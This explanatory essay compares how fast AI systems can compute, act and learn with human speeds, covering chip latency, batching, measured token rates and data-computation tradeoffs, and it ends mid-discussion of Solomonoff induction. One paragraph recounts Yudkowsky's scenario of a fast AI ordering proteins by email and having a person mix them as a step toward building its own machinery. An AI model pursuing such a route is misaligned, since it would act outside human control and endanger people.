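# Whether limits on computation and learning efficiency bound how fast AI can plan and act compared with people

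## What "faster than a person" can mean

Large language models, the AI systems behind most current chatbots and software agents, need time to compute each answer or action. Training, the process by which a model acquires its abilities from text, feedback or practice, also takes time. A developer who wants a model to make better decisions can use more computation for each decision, train the model for longer, or let it gather more experience. Each option adds its own delay, and the question is how those delays compare with the time people take to think, learn and act.

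The delays might keep AI near or below human speed on most tasks that matter. They might only limit its lead, so that an AI could work ten or a hundred times faster than a person but not a million times. Or they might make no difference in practice, because better chips, better methods and more money remove each delay soon after it appears. The answer depends a good deal on what one chooses to time.

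### The argument from fast circuits

The best-known case for very fast AI starts from hardware. In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom put the peak rate of a biological neuron at about 200 firings per second. The research group AI Impacts reprints the passage in *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. A modern processor runs at about two billion cycles per second, roughly ten million times as many. Bostrom also estimated that electronic components can communicate about two million times faster than neurons, according to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of the chapter.

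In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2006) imagines a mind sped up a millionfold, which would do more than 19,000 years of thinking in one calendar week. A more cautious version of the argument assumes a thousand transistor operations for each neuron firing and still gives a 10,000-fold speed-up.

*LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, an essay on Gwern.net, restates the case for language models as they stood in 2025. It starts from a demonstration in which an openly available model, running on Cerebras chips, wrote about 1,500 tokens (word-sized pieces of text) per second and finished a task in 1.5 seconds. The essay lists about ten ways to go faster, from terser reasoning to chips with a single model wired into them, and includes a guess that combining them all might cut the task to about 10 milliseconds. Nobody has built such a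 system, so the figure is little more than an informed enthusiast's view of how much faster these models could get.

We can't tell how fast an AI thinks from transistor switching speed alone, because a single switch is not a thought. This is Ege Erdil's main objection in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*. We also need to know how many operations a thought takes and how many of them must wait for others to finish.

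### From operations to answers

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which average a little less than an English word. To write one token, the system runs its input through the model's layers, which is called a forward pass, and gets a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one and adds it to the text. The next pass cannot begin until the system has picked that token, because the token is part of the new input.

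Writing is therefore serial work, in which each step needs the result of the step before. Within one layer, a chip can do huge numbers of multiplications in parallel, meaning at the same time. Engineers count this arithmetic in FLOP, single operations on decimal numbers. Two systems can perform the same number of FLOP and finish at very different times if one has to do more of the work in sequence.

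The same distinction separates latency from throughput. Latency is the time one result takes from request to completion. Throughput is the total work a system does per second across all the requests it is running. A server that gives each of 200 users 100 tokens per second has a throughput of 20,000 tokens per second, but each user still waits three seconds for a 300-token answer. Adding servers raises throughput but doesn't shorten that wait. A thousand copies of a model can check a thousand documents in the time one copy needs to check one, but they cannot carry out the tenth step of an argument until the ninth is done.

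A single person can do much less of this sort of work in parallel. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, reviewed the evidence that deliberate thought follows one strand at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider candidate moves one after another. An AI system that explores many candidates at once could reach a decision before a person does, even if each of its lines of reasoning is no faster than the person's.

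How long a model takes also depends on how much reasoning it does before it answers or acts. Inference compute is the computation a trained model uses to produce an answer or action, as distinct from the computation used to train it. Current systems can use a lot of it, writing thousands of tokens of reasoning before they start a reply. The deliberation cost is the time, tokens or money this reasoning takes.

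Response times of AI systems need careful interpretation. In a person, a slow response can indicate effort or difficulty. In most AI systems, Nathanael Jo and Ashia Wilson (2026) point out in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, the delay mostly reflects hardware, network traffic and how the operator groups requests together. A model can become several times faster, with no change in ability, because its owner moved it to other machines. For models that adjust how long they reason, Jo and Wilson propose a statistical model of the resources used, whether measured in seconds, reasoning tokens or FLOP, with a separate term for the influence of hardware and server load.

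### Four speeds and their human yardsticks

"Faster than a person" can mean that an AI takes less time to produce a token, make a decision, finish a task, or learn a skill. A system can be much faster than a person at one of these and slower at another.

Token speeds are most naturally compared with human reading and typing speeds. Marc Brysbaert's *How many words do we read per minute?* (2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words per minute, or about 250 milliseconds per word. Most adults fall between 175 and 300 words per minute. Typing is slower: *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes* (2018), by Vivek Dhakal, Anna Maria Feit and colleagues, recorded 168,000 volunteers who averaged about 52 words per minute, or more than a second per word. The volunteers were mostly young visitors to a typing-practice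 website, and they were copying sentences they had just read, so the figure excludes time spent thinking of what to say.

There is little doubt that models are faster than people in time per token. A model that writes 100 tokens per second produces roughly 75 words per second, or 4,500 per minute, which is about nineteen times the human reading rate and almost ninety times the typing rate. The token speed in the Cerebras demonstration was fifteen times higher.

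The comparison is different for decisions. Simple reaction time, the delay between seeing a signal and pressing a button, limits how fast people can respond. David Woods, John Wyma and colleagues (2015), in *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, measured a mean of 231 milliseconds in 1,469 adults, or 213 after subtracting the delay of the screen and mouse. They attributed about 131 milliseconds to detecting the signal and the rest to starting the finger movement. In 213 milliseconds, a model at 100 tokens per second can write 21 tokens. If it first writes a thousand tokens of reasoning, it needs ten seconds, far longer than a person needs to brake or catch a ball.

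Most human decisions involve more than pressing a button. Zheng and Meister put them on a common scale using bits, the unit of information theory, where one bit settles a choice between two equally likely options. They estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits per second. An advanced typist makes ten keystrokes a second, and English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit, for a total of about ten bits per second. Meister explained the number to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, by saying that a typist could produce roughly 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second; ten yes-or-no choices distinguish 1,024 possibilities. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a paper on brain-computer interfaces, stresses that the rate counts only differences that matter to the task, such as which key the typist presses but not how hard.

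The estimate is rough. Zheng and Meister's table lists about 5 bits per second for choice-reaction experiments, 18 for memorising a shuffled deck of cards, and 28 to 45 for reading. It lists spoken language twice, at 13 bits per second for listening to English and 39 for speech across 17 languages, so the method of counting alone may account for a factor of three.

*Neuron* published the paper in 2025, and Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski replied in *Nature Neuroscience* that year. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) recounts their objection that the limit seems to hold for deliberate cognition but not for the unconscious control of movement, which they think engages most of the neurons in the central nervous system. The objection matters for robots because they compete with people at controlling movement. It does not dispute the figure for reading, writing and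 conscious choice.

Measured the same way as the typist's output, the output of a model that writes 75 words a second is about 375 bits per second, nearly forty times the human figure. But bits per second measure how fast choices are made, not how good they are. A chess move chosen from about thirty legal ones carries about five bits, whether the player spent two seconds or twenty minutes on it.

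There is least agreement about how to measure learning. Sample efficiency means how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill, and people look very good or rather ordinary at it depending on what counts as data. Zheng and Meister calculate that a person who absorbed information at the limit of human perception, day and night for a hundred years, would take in less than 4 gigabytes. The AI researcher Yann LeCun counts the raw signal instead. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* reports his estimate that a child's eyes have delivered about 10<sup>15</sup> bytes by the age of four, 50 times as much as the biggest collections of training text hold. His total is more than 200,000 times Zheng and Meister's, and nobody knows how much of the raw signal a child learns from.

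Once one AI model has learned a skill, its developer can copy that skill to every other machine in very little time, which is a large advantage that sample counts don't measure.

### What a whole task takes

A finished task combines all of this. For an AI agent, meaning a model that works through a task in steps and uses tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code, the elapsed time is approximately:

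task time = steps × (tokens per step × time per token + tool wait) + waiting for experiments + time to learn what is missing

Tool wait is the time spent waiting for a web page to load or a test suite to run. An experiment is any process that the agent cannot speed up but whose result it needs, such as a chemical reaction or the training run of another model. The last term is zero if the model already has the skill.

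Suppose an agent needs 200 steps of 300 tokens each, writes 100 tokens per second, and waits 5 seconds for a tool at every step. Each step takes 8 seconds, 3 of them spent writing, so the job takes 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes. If the model writes ten times faster, the writing takes 0.3 seconds per step but the waiting doesn't change, so the job still takes nearly 18 minutes.

| Change to the example | Task time | Speed-up |
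|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 min | 1.0 |
| Tokens ten times faster | 17.7 min | 1.5 |
| Tokens take no time at all | 16.7 min | 1.6 |
| Tool wait cut from 5 to 2.5 seconds | 18.3 min | 1.5 |
| Half as many steps | 13.3 min | 2.0 |

Halving the time an agent waits for tools shortens a task almost as much as making the model ten times faster, and halving the number of steps shortens it more than either.

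The general rule is Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who made the point in 1967 about adding processors to a computer. If the work that takes up a share *p* of the original time becomes *s* times faster, the whole job becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. In the example, writing takes up 600 of the 1,600 seconds, so *p* is 0.375, and no improvement in token speed can make the job more than 1.6 times faster. This limit depends only on *p*. A mathematical proof that needs no tools or experiments has a *p* close to 1, so a model that is ten times faster finishes it in about a tenth of the time.

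The formula also shows how an agent's lead over people can be smaller on a whole task than in generating tokens. A person who did the same 200 steps, thought through the same number of words at reading pace, and waited for the same tools would need about 3.4 hours, compared with the agent's 27 minutes. This comparison is generous to the person in some ways and unfair in others, but it gives a sense of scale. The agent's nineteenfold lead in words per minute becomes a less than eightfold lead on the task. If its tokens came ten times faster, it would lead by a factor of about 12, and it could never get much beyond that while the tools stayed the same. If the task also included an experiment that takes a day, the original agent would need a day and 27 minutes, only about 11% less than the person's day and 3.4 hours.

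None of these terms is fixed. More thinking per step may reduce the number of steps, and a learner can often make up for scarce data with extra computation. A model can also work while it waits. *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* suggests that a model waiting for a user's reply could plan for the likeliest replies, so that its response is ready when the user answers. Tools built for human users can become faster once most of their users are machines.

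Yudkowsky's own scenario from 2006 includes such a wait. He imagined a fast intelligence that designs proteins, orders them from commercial laboratories by email, and has someone mix the vials that arrive by courier, as a first step towards building its own machinery. He estimated that this would take about a week, nearly all of it for synthesis and delivery. He argued that a mind with the equivalent of 19,000 years to think during that week might well find a quicker route than his.

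## How quickly hardware can produce one step of thought

Language models fall far short of the millionfold speed-up that Yudkowsky imagined. Their closest equivalent to a step of thought is the forward pass, and estimates of the shortest practical pass range from 0.7 to 20 milliseconds, or about 1,400 to 50 tokens per second. The estimates differ mainly in how many chips share the work and how long those chips take to exchange results.

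### A chain of multiplications

Almost all leading language models are transformers, a type of network that sends text through a stack of layers, often about a hundred. The network represents each token as a list of numbers, typically 8,000 to 16,000. Each layer multiplies this list by matrices, which are large grids of numbers set during training, and does some other operations that take less computation. The numbers in the matrices are the model's parameters. The network uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition per token, so processing a token takes roughly two FLOP per parameter.

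With enough chips, all the individual multiplications in a matrix multiplication can happen at once, but each layer needs the output of the one before. A layer usually contains about two matrix multiplications that have to happen in order, which makes a chain of 100 to 200 in every pass. Extra chips can share the added work of a wider model, but they can't shorten the longer chain in a deeper one.

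A processor's clock speed gives little idea of how long a matrix multiplication takes. In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, Ege Erdil gives figures for the A100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) that Nvidia introduced in 2020 and that many AI companies used. Its clock ticks 1.41 billion times per second. Fetching a number from the nearest on-chip memory takes about 30 ticks, and from the next nearest 200 to 350. Starting a job also takes time, and even the smallest matrix multiplication needs about 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 ticks.

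The parameters are stored in a larger memory next to the processor, and reading them often takes longer than the arithmetic. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, illustrated this in 2022 with a hypothetical model of 16 matrices, each 4,096 by 4,096, whose parameters fill half a gigabyte. To process one token, an A100 GPU takes 1.6 microseconds to do the arithmetic and 330 microseconds to read the parameters, so its arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

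Operators avoid this waste by batching, or processing tokens from many users together. In Steinhardt's example, a batch of 256 tokens takes about 350 microseconds of reading and 400 of arithmetic. The two can overlap, so the chip produces 256 tokens in little more time than it needs for one.

### How short a pass can get

Steinhardt then asked how short a pass could become if the operator used as many chips as would help. Cut each matrix into square blocks, *m* numbers on a side, and give each block its own chip. A matrix with *d* rows and columns then occupies (*d*/*m*)² chips. Let *b* be the number of tokens in a batch, and let each number take up two bytes. Each chip has three jobs for every multiplication:

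- It receives *mb* numbers over the network and sends *mb* back. This takes 4*mb*/*B* seconds, where *B* is the network bandwidth in bytes per second.
- It reads its block and its inputs from memory and writes its results. This takes (2*m*² + 4*mb*)/*M* seconds, where *M* is the memory bandwidth.
- It does the arithmetic, which takes 2*m*²*b*/*C* seconds, where *C* is the chip's speed in FLOP per second.

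The jobs overlap, so the multiplication takes as long as the slowest of them. The chip is fully busy only if the slowest is the arithmetic. If the network is fast enough to ignore, that condition simplifies to 2/*m* + 1/*b* ≤ *M*/*C*. The least work that satisfies it comes from setting *m* and *b* both equal to 3*C*/*M*, and putting those values into the arithmetic time gives:

shortest time per multiplication at full use = 54*C*² / *M*³

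An A100 does 312 trillion FLOP per second and reads about 2 trillion bytes per second. At these rates, the best block is 468 numbers on a side, with a batch of 468 tokens, and the multiplication takes about 0.7 microseconds. A slower network requires larger blocks, because traffic grows in proportion to the block's side length, *m*, while arithmetic grows in proportion to *m*². For machines with eight A100s each and fast links between them, Steinhardt's fuller formula gives 1.2 microseconds.

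Under this formula, if memory bandwidth stays the same, faster arithmetic makes the shortest fully efficient multiplication take longer, because the chip needs a bigger block and a bigger batch to stay busy. Doubling the memory bandwidth cuts that time to one eighth.

Real chips reach perhaps 30% to 50% of their advertised arithmetic speed, and each multiplication also has a fixed delay of a microsecond or two. Steinhardt therefore allowed 4 to 5 microseconds per multiplication. Chinchilla, a large DeepMind model from 2022, performs 160 multiplications in sequence, so one pass through the model would take about 0.7 milliseconds. A person takes about 250 milliseconds to read a word. He estimated that running a model of this kind at that speed would take between 512 and 2,048 GPUs, which large operators already had.

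An operator willing to leave some arithmetic capacity unused can go faster still. If the block size and the batch size both shrink by a factor of *k*, each chip's arithmetic falls by a factor of *k*³, but its memory traffic falls only by *k*². Memory traffic then limits the speed, so the multiplication finishes *k*² times sooner and the arithmetic units are busy only 1/*k* of the time.

With *k* = 2, the model runs on four times as many chips, and each pass serves half as many users, who get their tokens four times faster. The system produces twice as many tokens with four times as many chips, so each token costs twice as much. Steinhardt's formula leaves out fixed delays, which he knew would eventually prevent further speedups.

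In 2023 Steinhardt used the same reasoning to forecast the speed of language models in 2030. *What will GPT-2030 look like?* takes 380 words per minute as the rate of human thought. Its median forecast is five times that rate, or about 42 tokens per second, with a range from half to 20 times human speed. In the median case, operators could reach 125 times human speed by paying five times as much per FLOP. He chose a median of five times human speed partly because he expected further speed to bring diminishing practical benefits, so the number is a guess about what companies will want as well as what chips can do.

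### Delays between chips

Erdil estimated in 2024 that a pass takes much longer. A matrix multiplication large enough to use an A100 efficiently takes at least about 100 microseconds, and he assumed 200 of them in sequence, two for each of 100 layers. That comes to 20 milliseconds per pass, or 50 tokens per second for each user.

Erdil's pass is nearly 30 times longer than Steinhardt's, mainly because he timed one chip doing a large, efficient multiplication, while Steinhardt spread each multiplication over hundreds of chips. Erdil's own minimum of 4.5 microseconds, multiplied by 200, gives 0.9 milliseconds, close to Steinhardt's answer. The two agree fairly well about what one chip can do, but it is harder to determine what happens when hundreds of chips have to work together.

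When chips share a matrix, each computes part of the result, and they have to combine the parts before the next multiplication can start. *Inference economics of language models*, a 2025 paper from the research group Epoch AI, includes this step in its model. The paper divides a pass into arithmetic, memory reads, network transfers and fixed delays, then searches for the fastest arrangement of chips at each cost.

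The fixed delays turned out to matter most for fast systems. On a standard server with eight H100s, the Nvidia generation after the A100, one common method of combining results takes 30 microseconds even for a single-byte message. In a pass with 200 such exchanges, they take 6 milliseconds, excluding arithmetic. That delay alone limits the system to 167 tokens per second and is more than eight times as long as Steinhardt's entire pass.

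More network bandwidth would barely help, because the messages are small. Epoch AI calculates that bandwidth becomes the main problem only for messages above about 10 megabytes. For a typical large model, that means batches of 500 tokens or more on each chip, which is larger than anyone who wants fast answers would use.

To see how the delay affects Steinhardt's trade, suppose the arithmetic and memory reads take 20 milliseconds per pass when the chips are fully busy, and the exchanges add a fixed 6 milliseconds, during which the chips are idle.

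| Reduction in block and batch size (*k*) | Work per pass | Exchanges per pass | Tokens per second | Relative cost per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 ms | 6 ms | 38 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 ms | 6 ms | 91 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 1.25 ms | 6 ms | 138 | 18 |
| 10 | 0.2 ms | 6 ms | 161 | 238 |

At *k* = 10, the exchanges cut the speed from 5,000 tokens per second to 161 and raise the cost from ten times the starting cost to more than 200 times. A sensible operator would choose a much smaller *k* or give the chips other work during the exchanges, but no arrangement can exceed 167 tokens per second while each pass yields one token and the exchanges take 6 milliseconds. Epoch AI therefore considers the delay crucial to explaining why companies don't serve language models much faster.

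The figure of thirty microseconds depends on particular equipment and software, though. Light crosses a ten-metre room in about 33 nanoseconds, roughly 1/900 of that time, so engineers have a lot of room to shorten the exchanges.

Epoch AI also found two rough rules for the speed of a dense transformer, which uses all its parameters for every token. Speed falls with the square root of the number of parameters, so a model four times as large runs at half the speed. It rises with the cube root of memory bandwidth, so doubling the speed takes eight times the bandwidth. Bandwidth helps much less here than in Steinhardt's formula because faster memory doesn't reduce the delays between chips. The rules fit many newer models less well because those models use only some of their parameters for each token.

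The time a chip takes to read its memory also limits speed. An H100 needs 24 milliseconds to read all 80 gigabytes of its memory once. If parameters fill that memory and every pass uses them all, the chip can't take part in more than about 42 passes per second. To go faster, the operator has to spread the model over more chips, leaving some of each chip's memory empty.

### More than one token per pass

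A model can also get around these delays by producing several tokens in each pass. In the usual method, speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in a single pass. Because the drafted text is already there, the large model can compute its own prediction at every position at once, as it does when it reads a user's question. It keeps the draft up to the first token it rejects and replaces that token with one of its own, and the small model starts again from there. With a suitable rule for accepting tokens, the text is statistically the same as if the large model had written every token itself.

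Suppose a large model takes 10 milliseconds per pass and a small one takes 1 millisecond per token. The small model drafts four tokens, and the large one accepts each with a probability of 70%. A round takes 14 milliseconds and yields about 2.8 tokens on average, including one the large model always adds, so each token takes about 5 milliseconds instead of 10. Epoch AI estimates that in practice the method can up to double speed at no extra cost. Checking the drafts requires more arithmetic, but the arithmetic units in a fast system have spare capacity while the pass waits for memory reads and exchanges.

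The gain depends on how predictable the text is. Routine code is easy to draft, but a draft of an unusual step in an argument is more likely to fail the check, and the system then falls back to about one token per pass.

Diffusion language models start with a block of blank or scrambled tokens and revise all of them together over a series of passes. If a block of 256 tokens needs 32 passes, each pass yields eight tokens on average. The passes still have to happen in order, so the speed depends on how few passes the model can use without making the text worse.

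Another option is to shorten the chain. *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* suggests merging several layers into one wide layer, dropping the slowest kinds of layer, or letting a model stop early when a token is easy. These changes save time by reducing depth, but they require either more width, which mostly means more chips, or giving up a little accuracy. How much accuracy a model would lose is hard to predict without testing it.

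### Comparing chips with brains

In his essay, Erdil estimated that the brain's computing power is about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second, similar to an H100's, although the brain uses 20 watts and the chip uses 700. He also estimated that a pass through a leading model of 2024 took between 10<sup>11</sup> and 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP. By these estimates, a brain has enough computing power to run such a model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second. Erdil concluded that the models of the time did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense.

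Readers of the essay disagreed with him. One pointed out that FLOP per second measures what a chip delivers, while the figure for the brain estimates what goes on inside it. Simulating every neuron might take 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second, but another method might produce the same thoughts with far less. The same reader calculated that 50 tokens per second is around 18,000 lines of code per hour, easily 100 times what a programmer writes.

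Erdil replied that speed means little without quality, since anyone can generate random tokens very quickly and better tokens take longer. Judged by raw output speed, he added, a pocket calculator thinks faster than GPT-4. GPT-4 was slower per token than its predecessor GPT-3.5 (370 words per minute against 1,200 in Steinhardt's measurements from April 2023), but Erdil thought it fair to call GPT-4 the faster thinker on any demanding task.

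Another reader proposed comparing times only on tasks that both a person and a machine can do, and said the models of 2024 were already 10 to 100 times faster than people by that standard. This seems the better test, but it leaves out the period when a machine can barely do a task. Erdil's example was chess in 1997, when programs on ordinary computers needed vastly more time per move to match the best players. He accepted that such periods may be short, and that a machine that has just caught up with people may soon become much faster.

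An engineer who works on AI chips gave the most ambitious reply. A GPU runs a model by reusing the same arithmetic units. The engineer imagined a machine with a separate unit for every parameter, much as the brain has a separate synapse for every connection. For a model with 175 billion parameters, the machine would need about 310,000 times as many arithmetic units as an H100. The engineer thought it could run about a million times faster than a brain.

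Erdil replied that signals take time to cross a machine of that size. He calculated that a larger model, with 10<sup>15</sup> units, would need a chip area of about 2 square kilometres. If a signal had to cross a kilometre of it on every clock tick, the clock could not run faster than about 300,000 ticks per second, and each layer would still need the results of the one before. The engineer proposed dividing the machine into thousands of chips with optical links, with each group of chips handling one layer, but conceded that nobody was likely to build it, because using the same silicon for slower machines that share their hardware brings in more money.

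Each number that a matrix multiplication produces is a sum of many products. In principle, a machine with enough units could compute all the products at once, add them in pairs, then add the resulting sums in pairs, and so on. For a list of 16,384 numbers, this takes one round of multiplication and 14 rounds of addition. Two hundred matrix multiplications in sequence would then need about 3,000 rounds. If each round took a nanosecond, the pass would take 3 microseconds, which is more than 200 times faster than Steinhardt's 0.7 milliseconds and roughly 60,000 times faster than a person reads.

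Even this unrealistic machine falls well short of a millionfold advantage, and the real advantage would be smaller still because a signal can travel at most 30 centimetres in a nanosecond. A millionfold advantage would also need a shorter chain, several tokens per pass, or faster circuits.

The two sides were closer by the end of the exchange than at the start. One critic predicted that AI would eventually think and act at least 10 to 100 times faster than people. Erdil said he would probably agree if the claim allowed any amount of computation, but he expected the advantage to come from throughput or better software rather than the speed of each step.

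### Measured speeds and the price of speed

By late 2026, enough measurements exist to test these estimates. In October, OpenAI raised the default speed of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol for subscribers from 30 to 50 tokens per second, according to *OpenAI宣布GPT-6提速50%，额度却被锤只有Claude的1/5*, an article from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Some developers were unimpressed, and one posted measurements suggesting that GPT-6.1 had only returned to its first-day speed.

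Specialised hardware is much faster. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (August 2026) announced a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens per second, up to 14 times its standard speed. It uses chips from Cerebras, which makes each processor from an entire silicon wafer. Memory sits right beside the arithmetic units, and results that would otherwise cross cables between chips travel short distances over silicon. This design shortens memory reads and exchange delays, the two factors that matter most in Epoch AI's model.

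*Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026), Cerebras's own announcement, says that the service is 11 times faster than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and five times faster than the Fast mode of Claude Opus 4.8. These ratios imply speeds of about 68 and 150 tokens per second, respectively. Cerebras had an incentive to choose flattering comparisons, but it took its competitors' speeds from Artificial Analysis, which measures them independently.

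InferenceX, a public collection of tests on real hardware, gives the clearest view of what batching does. Morph's *InferenceX, explained* lists two runs of the model DeepSeek V4 Pro with the same length of question and answer. On Nvidia's B300 chips with a single user, the model began answering after 0.35 seconds and wrote 216 tokens per second. On the slightly older B200 with 64 users at once, each user waited 4.25 seconds for the first token and then got 40 per second. A 1,000-token answer would therefore take about 5 seconds for the single user and 29 seconds for each of the 64. But the busy system produced 2,560 tokens per second in total, nearly 12 times as many. Batching probably explains most of these differences, but not all, because the chips also differ.

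| System | Tokens per second | Time per token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, spring 2023 | 12 | 83 ms |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, 64 users | 40 | 25 ms |
| Erdil's estimate for efficient use of A100s | 50 | 20 ms |
| GPT-6 Astra, subscribers | 50 | 20 ms |
| Claude Fable 5 (implied) | 68 | 15 ms |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Fast mode (implied) | 150 | 6.7 ms |
| 200 exchanges of 30 microseconds | 167 | 6 ms |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, one user | 216 | 4.6 ms |
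| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | 1.3 ms |
| Steinhardt's estimate for A100s | 1,400 | 0.7 ms |

Companies divide text into tokens differently, so small differences in the table mean little. Erdil's 50 tokens per second describes ordinary service well but is far below the maximum. The single-user DeepSeek run is faster than the 167 tokens per second that exchange delays would allow in the worked example. Either the newer chips exchange results faster, the model needs fewer exchanges, or each pass yields more than one token. Ultrafast comes within a factor of two of Steinhardt's figure for A100s, although it runs a different model on very different chips.

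Steinhardt's forecast for 2030 has come true early. His median forecast was that models would run at five times his estimated rate of human thought. Fifty tokens per second is about six times that rate, and Ultrafast runs at about 89 times that rate. Erdil's claim that better tokens take longer also needs qualifying, because the table shows that GPT-6 Astra, which is far more capable than GPT-4 was in 2023, writes four times as fast. A larger model is slower than a smaller one on the same hardware, but better chips and methods have more than made up for this from one year to the next.

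Some laboratories now charge extra for faster output. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* offers GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 2.5 times the standard speed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the newer model at $50 per million output tokens at standard speed, $100 in Fast mode, and $25 in the Batch and Flex services for customers who can wait. MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra Pricing, API Cost, and Rollout* says this Fast mode is about 2.5 times as fast as the standard. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million output tokens and that its Fast mode is up to 2.5 times faster at double the price.

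Under Steinhardt's *k*² rule, doubling the cost would quadruple the speed. In late 2026, customers who pay double get 2.5 times the speed, up from the 1.5 times that earlier fast modes typically offered, according to MindStudio. Prices are only loose evidence about costs, because they include a profit margin and depend on what customers will pay. But they suggest that moderate speed-ups are fairly cheap, as Epoch AI's model would predict for a system that isn't yet close to the limit set by delays.

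Tokens per second can also mislead about how long a user waits. Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* separates the time to the first token from the time to the first token of the answer. The second can be much longer for a model that reasons before it replies.

An agent several hours into a task may well run slower than the advertised rate. A model keeps stored results for every earlier token in a conversation. Unlike the parameters, these results differ from user to user, so a chip serving a batch of users can't read them once for the whole batch. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX InferenceXv3*, which tests chips on the long conversations that AI agents produce, explains that this data strains the chips' fast memory and that operators have to move some of it to slower storage. Tests with short, fixed-length texts mostly miss this problem.

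This is also why FLOP alone is a poor measure of a chip's usefulness for running models. In November 2026, Epoch AI published an Inference Performance Index, which compares chips by memory and chip-to-chip communication as well as arithmetic. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by this measure, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision kind common in AI, grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips have evidently improved most in the ways that matter for running agents. But the index measures how much work the chips can do, not how soon one user gets the next token.

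The total rate at which the world's AI chips can produce tokens has grown much faster than the speed of a single stream. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates that the chips in place at the end of 2025 could have produced between 500 million and 20 billion tokens per second from a model similar to Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model, depending on the length of the texts. That is enough for 10 million to 400 million simultaneous streams at 50 tokens per second. The total more than triples each year, while the ordinary speed of OpenAI's leading model rose only about fourfold between the spring of 2023 and October 2026. Companies had little reason to raise that speed until recently. According to Epoch AI, they considered 10 tokens per second good enough because people could read no faster, and this standard became obsolete only with the spread of long reasoning and software agents.

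## Why learning from less data takes more computation

Faster chips help a model use the skills it already has more quickly. A model that lacks a skill has to learn it from examples or practice, and those may arrive slowly. It can often learn from fewer examples if it does more computation on each one.

Suppose a panel has 100 switches and a lamp that is lit whenever an odd number of five particular switches are on. A learner has to find those five from examples, each showing a random setting of all the switches and whether the lamp is lit. There are about 75 million ways to choose five switches from 100, and each example rules out roughly half of the remaining wrong choices. After about 35 examples, the right choice is almost certainly the only one left, but the simplest way to find it is to check all 75 million. With slightly more than 100 examples, the learner can treat them as equations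 and solve them in about a million steps. Tripling the data therefore cuts the computation by a factor of a hundred or more.

A learner can also go over the same data again, use a larger model, or reason about what it has seen. Reasoning can help because a real learner has limited computing power. In classical information theory, no calculation adds information to the data it starts from, but *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the theory assumes unlimited computing power. One of the paper's examples is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that knew only the rules of its board games and became better than any person by playing against itself. The rules of chess already determine the best moves, so a learner with unlimited computation would gain nothing from practice, but AlphaZero gained a great deal because its computation was limited.

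Computer scientists have wondered since 1989 whether learners can avoid this exchange of data for computation. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness*, Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025) proved that for some problems they can't, under a standard assumption about how hard certain logic puzzles are. They built a learning problem around a puzzle with *n* unknowns. Each useful example identifies the puzzle and reveals a piece of its solution in coded form. After one such example, a learner could solve the puzzle by trying every possibility, but the time this takes grows exponentially with *n*. With a number of examples proportional to *n*, the learner can piece the solution together in about *n* steps. If the number of examples is below a certain fraction of *n*, every method takes exponential time.

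Blanc and colleagues designed their problem so that learning from less data would take as much extra computation as possible, and the increase may be much smaller in ordinary problems. *On statistics, computation and scalability* (2013) describes statistical problems, such as removing noise from a signal, in which methods that used less computation needed only a little more data.

More computation doesn't always take more time, because different chips can check different sets of switches at once. Wide neural networks do something similar on these puzzles, according to *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (2023), because their many units search in parallel. But repeated passes over the data and long chains of reasoning are harder to divide among chips.

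### An ideal learner that no computer can run

Around 1960, the mathematician Ray Solomonoff described an extreme case of using more computation to learn from less data. His learner predicts a sequence of bits by considering every computer program that could have produced the bits so far. A program *k* bits long starts with a weight of about 2<sup>−*k*</sup>, so shorter programs count for more. The learner drops each program that gets a bit wrong and predicts the next bit by a weighted vote of the rest.

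This method needs remarkably little data. Suppose the shortest program that produces the sequence has *k* bits, and let *e<sub>n</sub>* be the probability that the learner gives to the wrong value of bit *n*. The correct program never drops out, so the learner gives the whole true sequence a probability of at least about 2<sup>−*k*</sup>. That probability is the product of all the terms (1 − *e<sub>n</sub>*). Taking logarithms, and using the fact that *e* is never more than −ln(1 − *e*), gives:

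*e*<sub>1</sub> + *e*<sub>2</sub> + *e*<sub>3</sub> + … ≤ *k* ln 2

*Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) states this bound with a small added term. For a 1,000-bit program, the total error over an endless sequence is at most about 693. Someone guessing by coin flips would reach that total after 1,386 bits.

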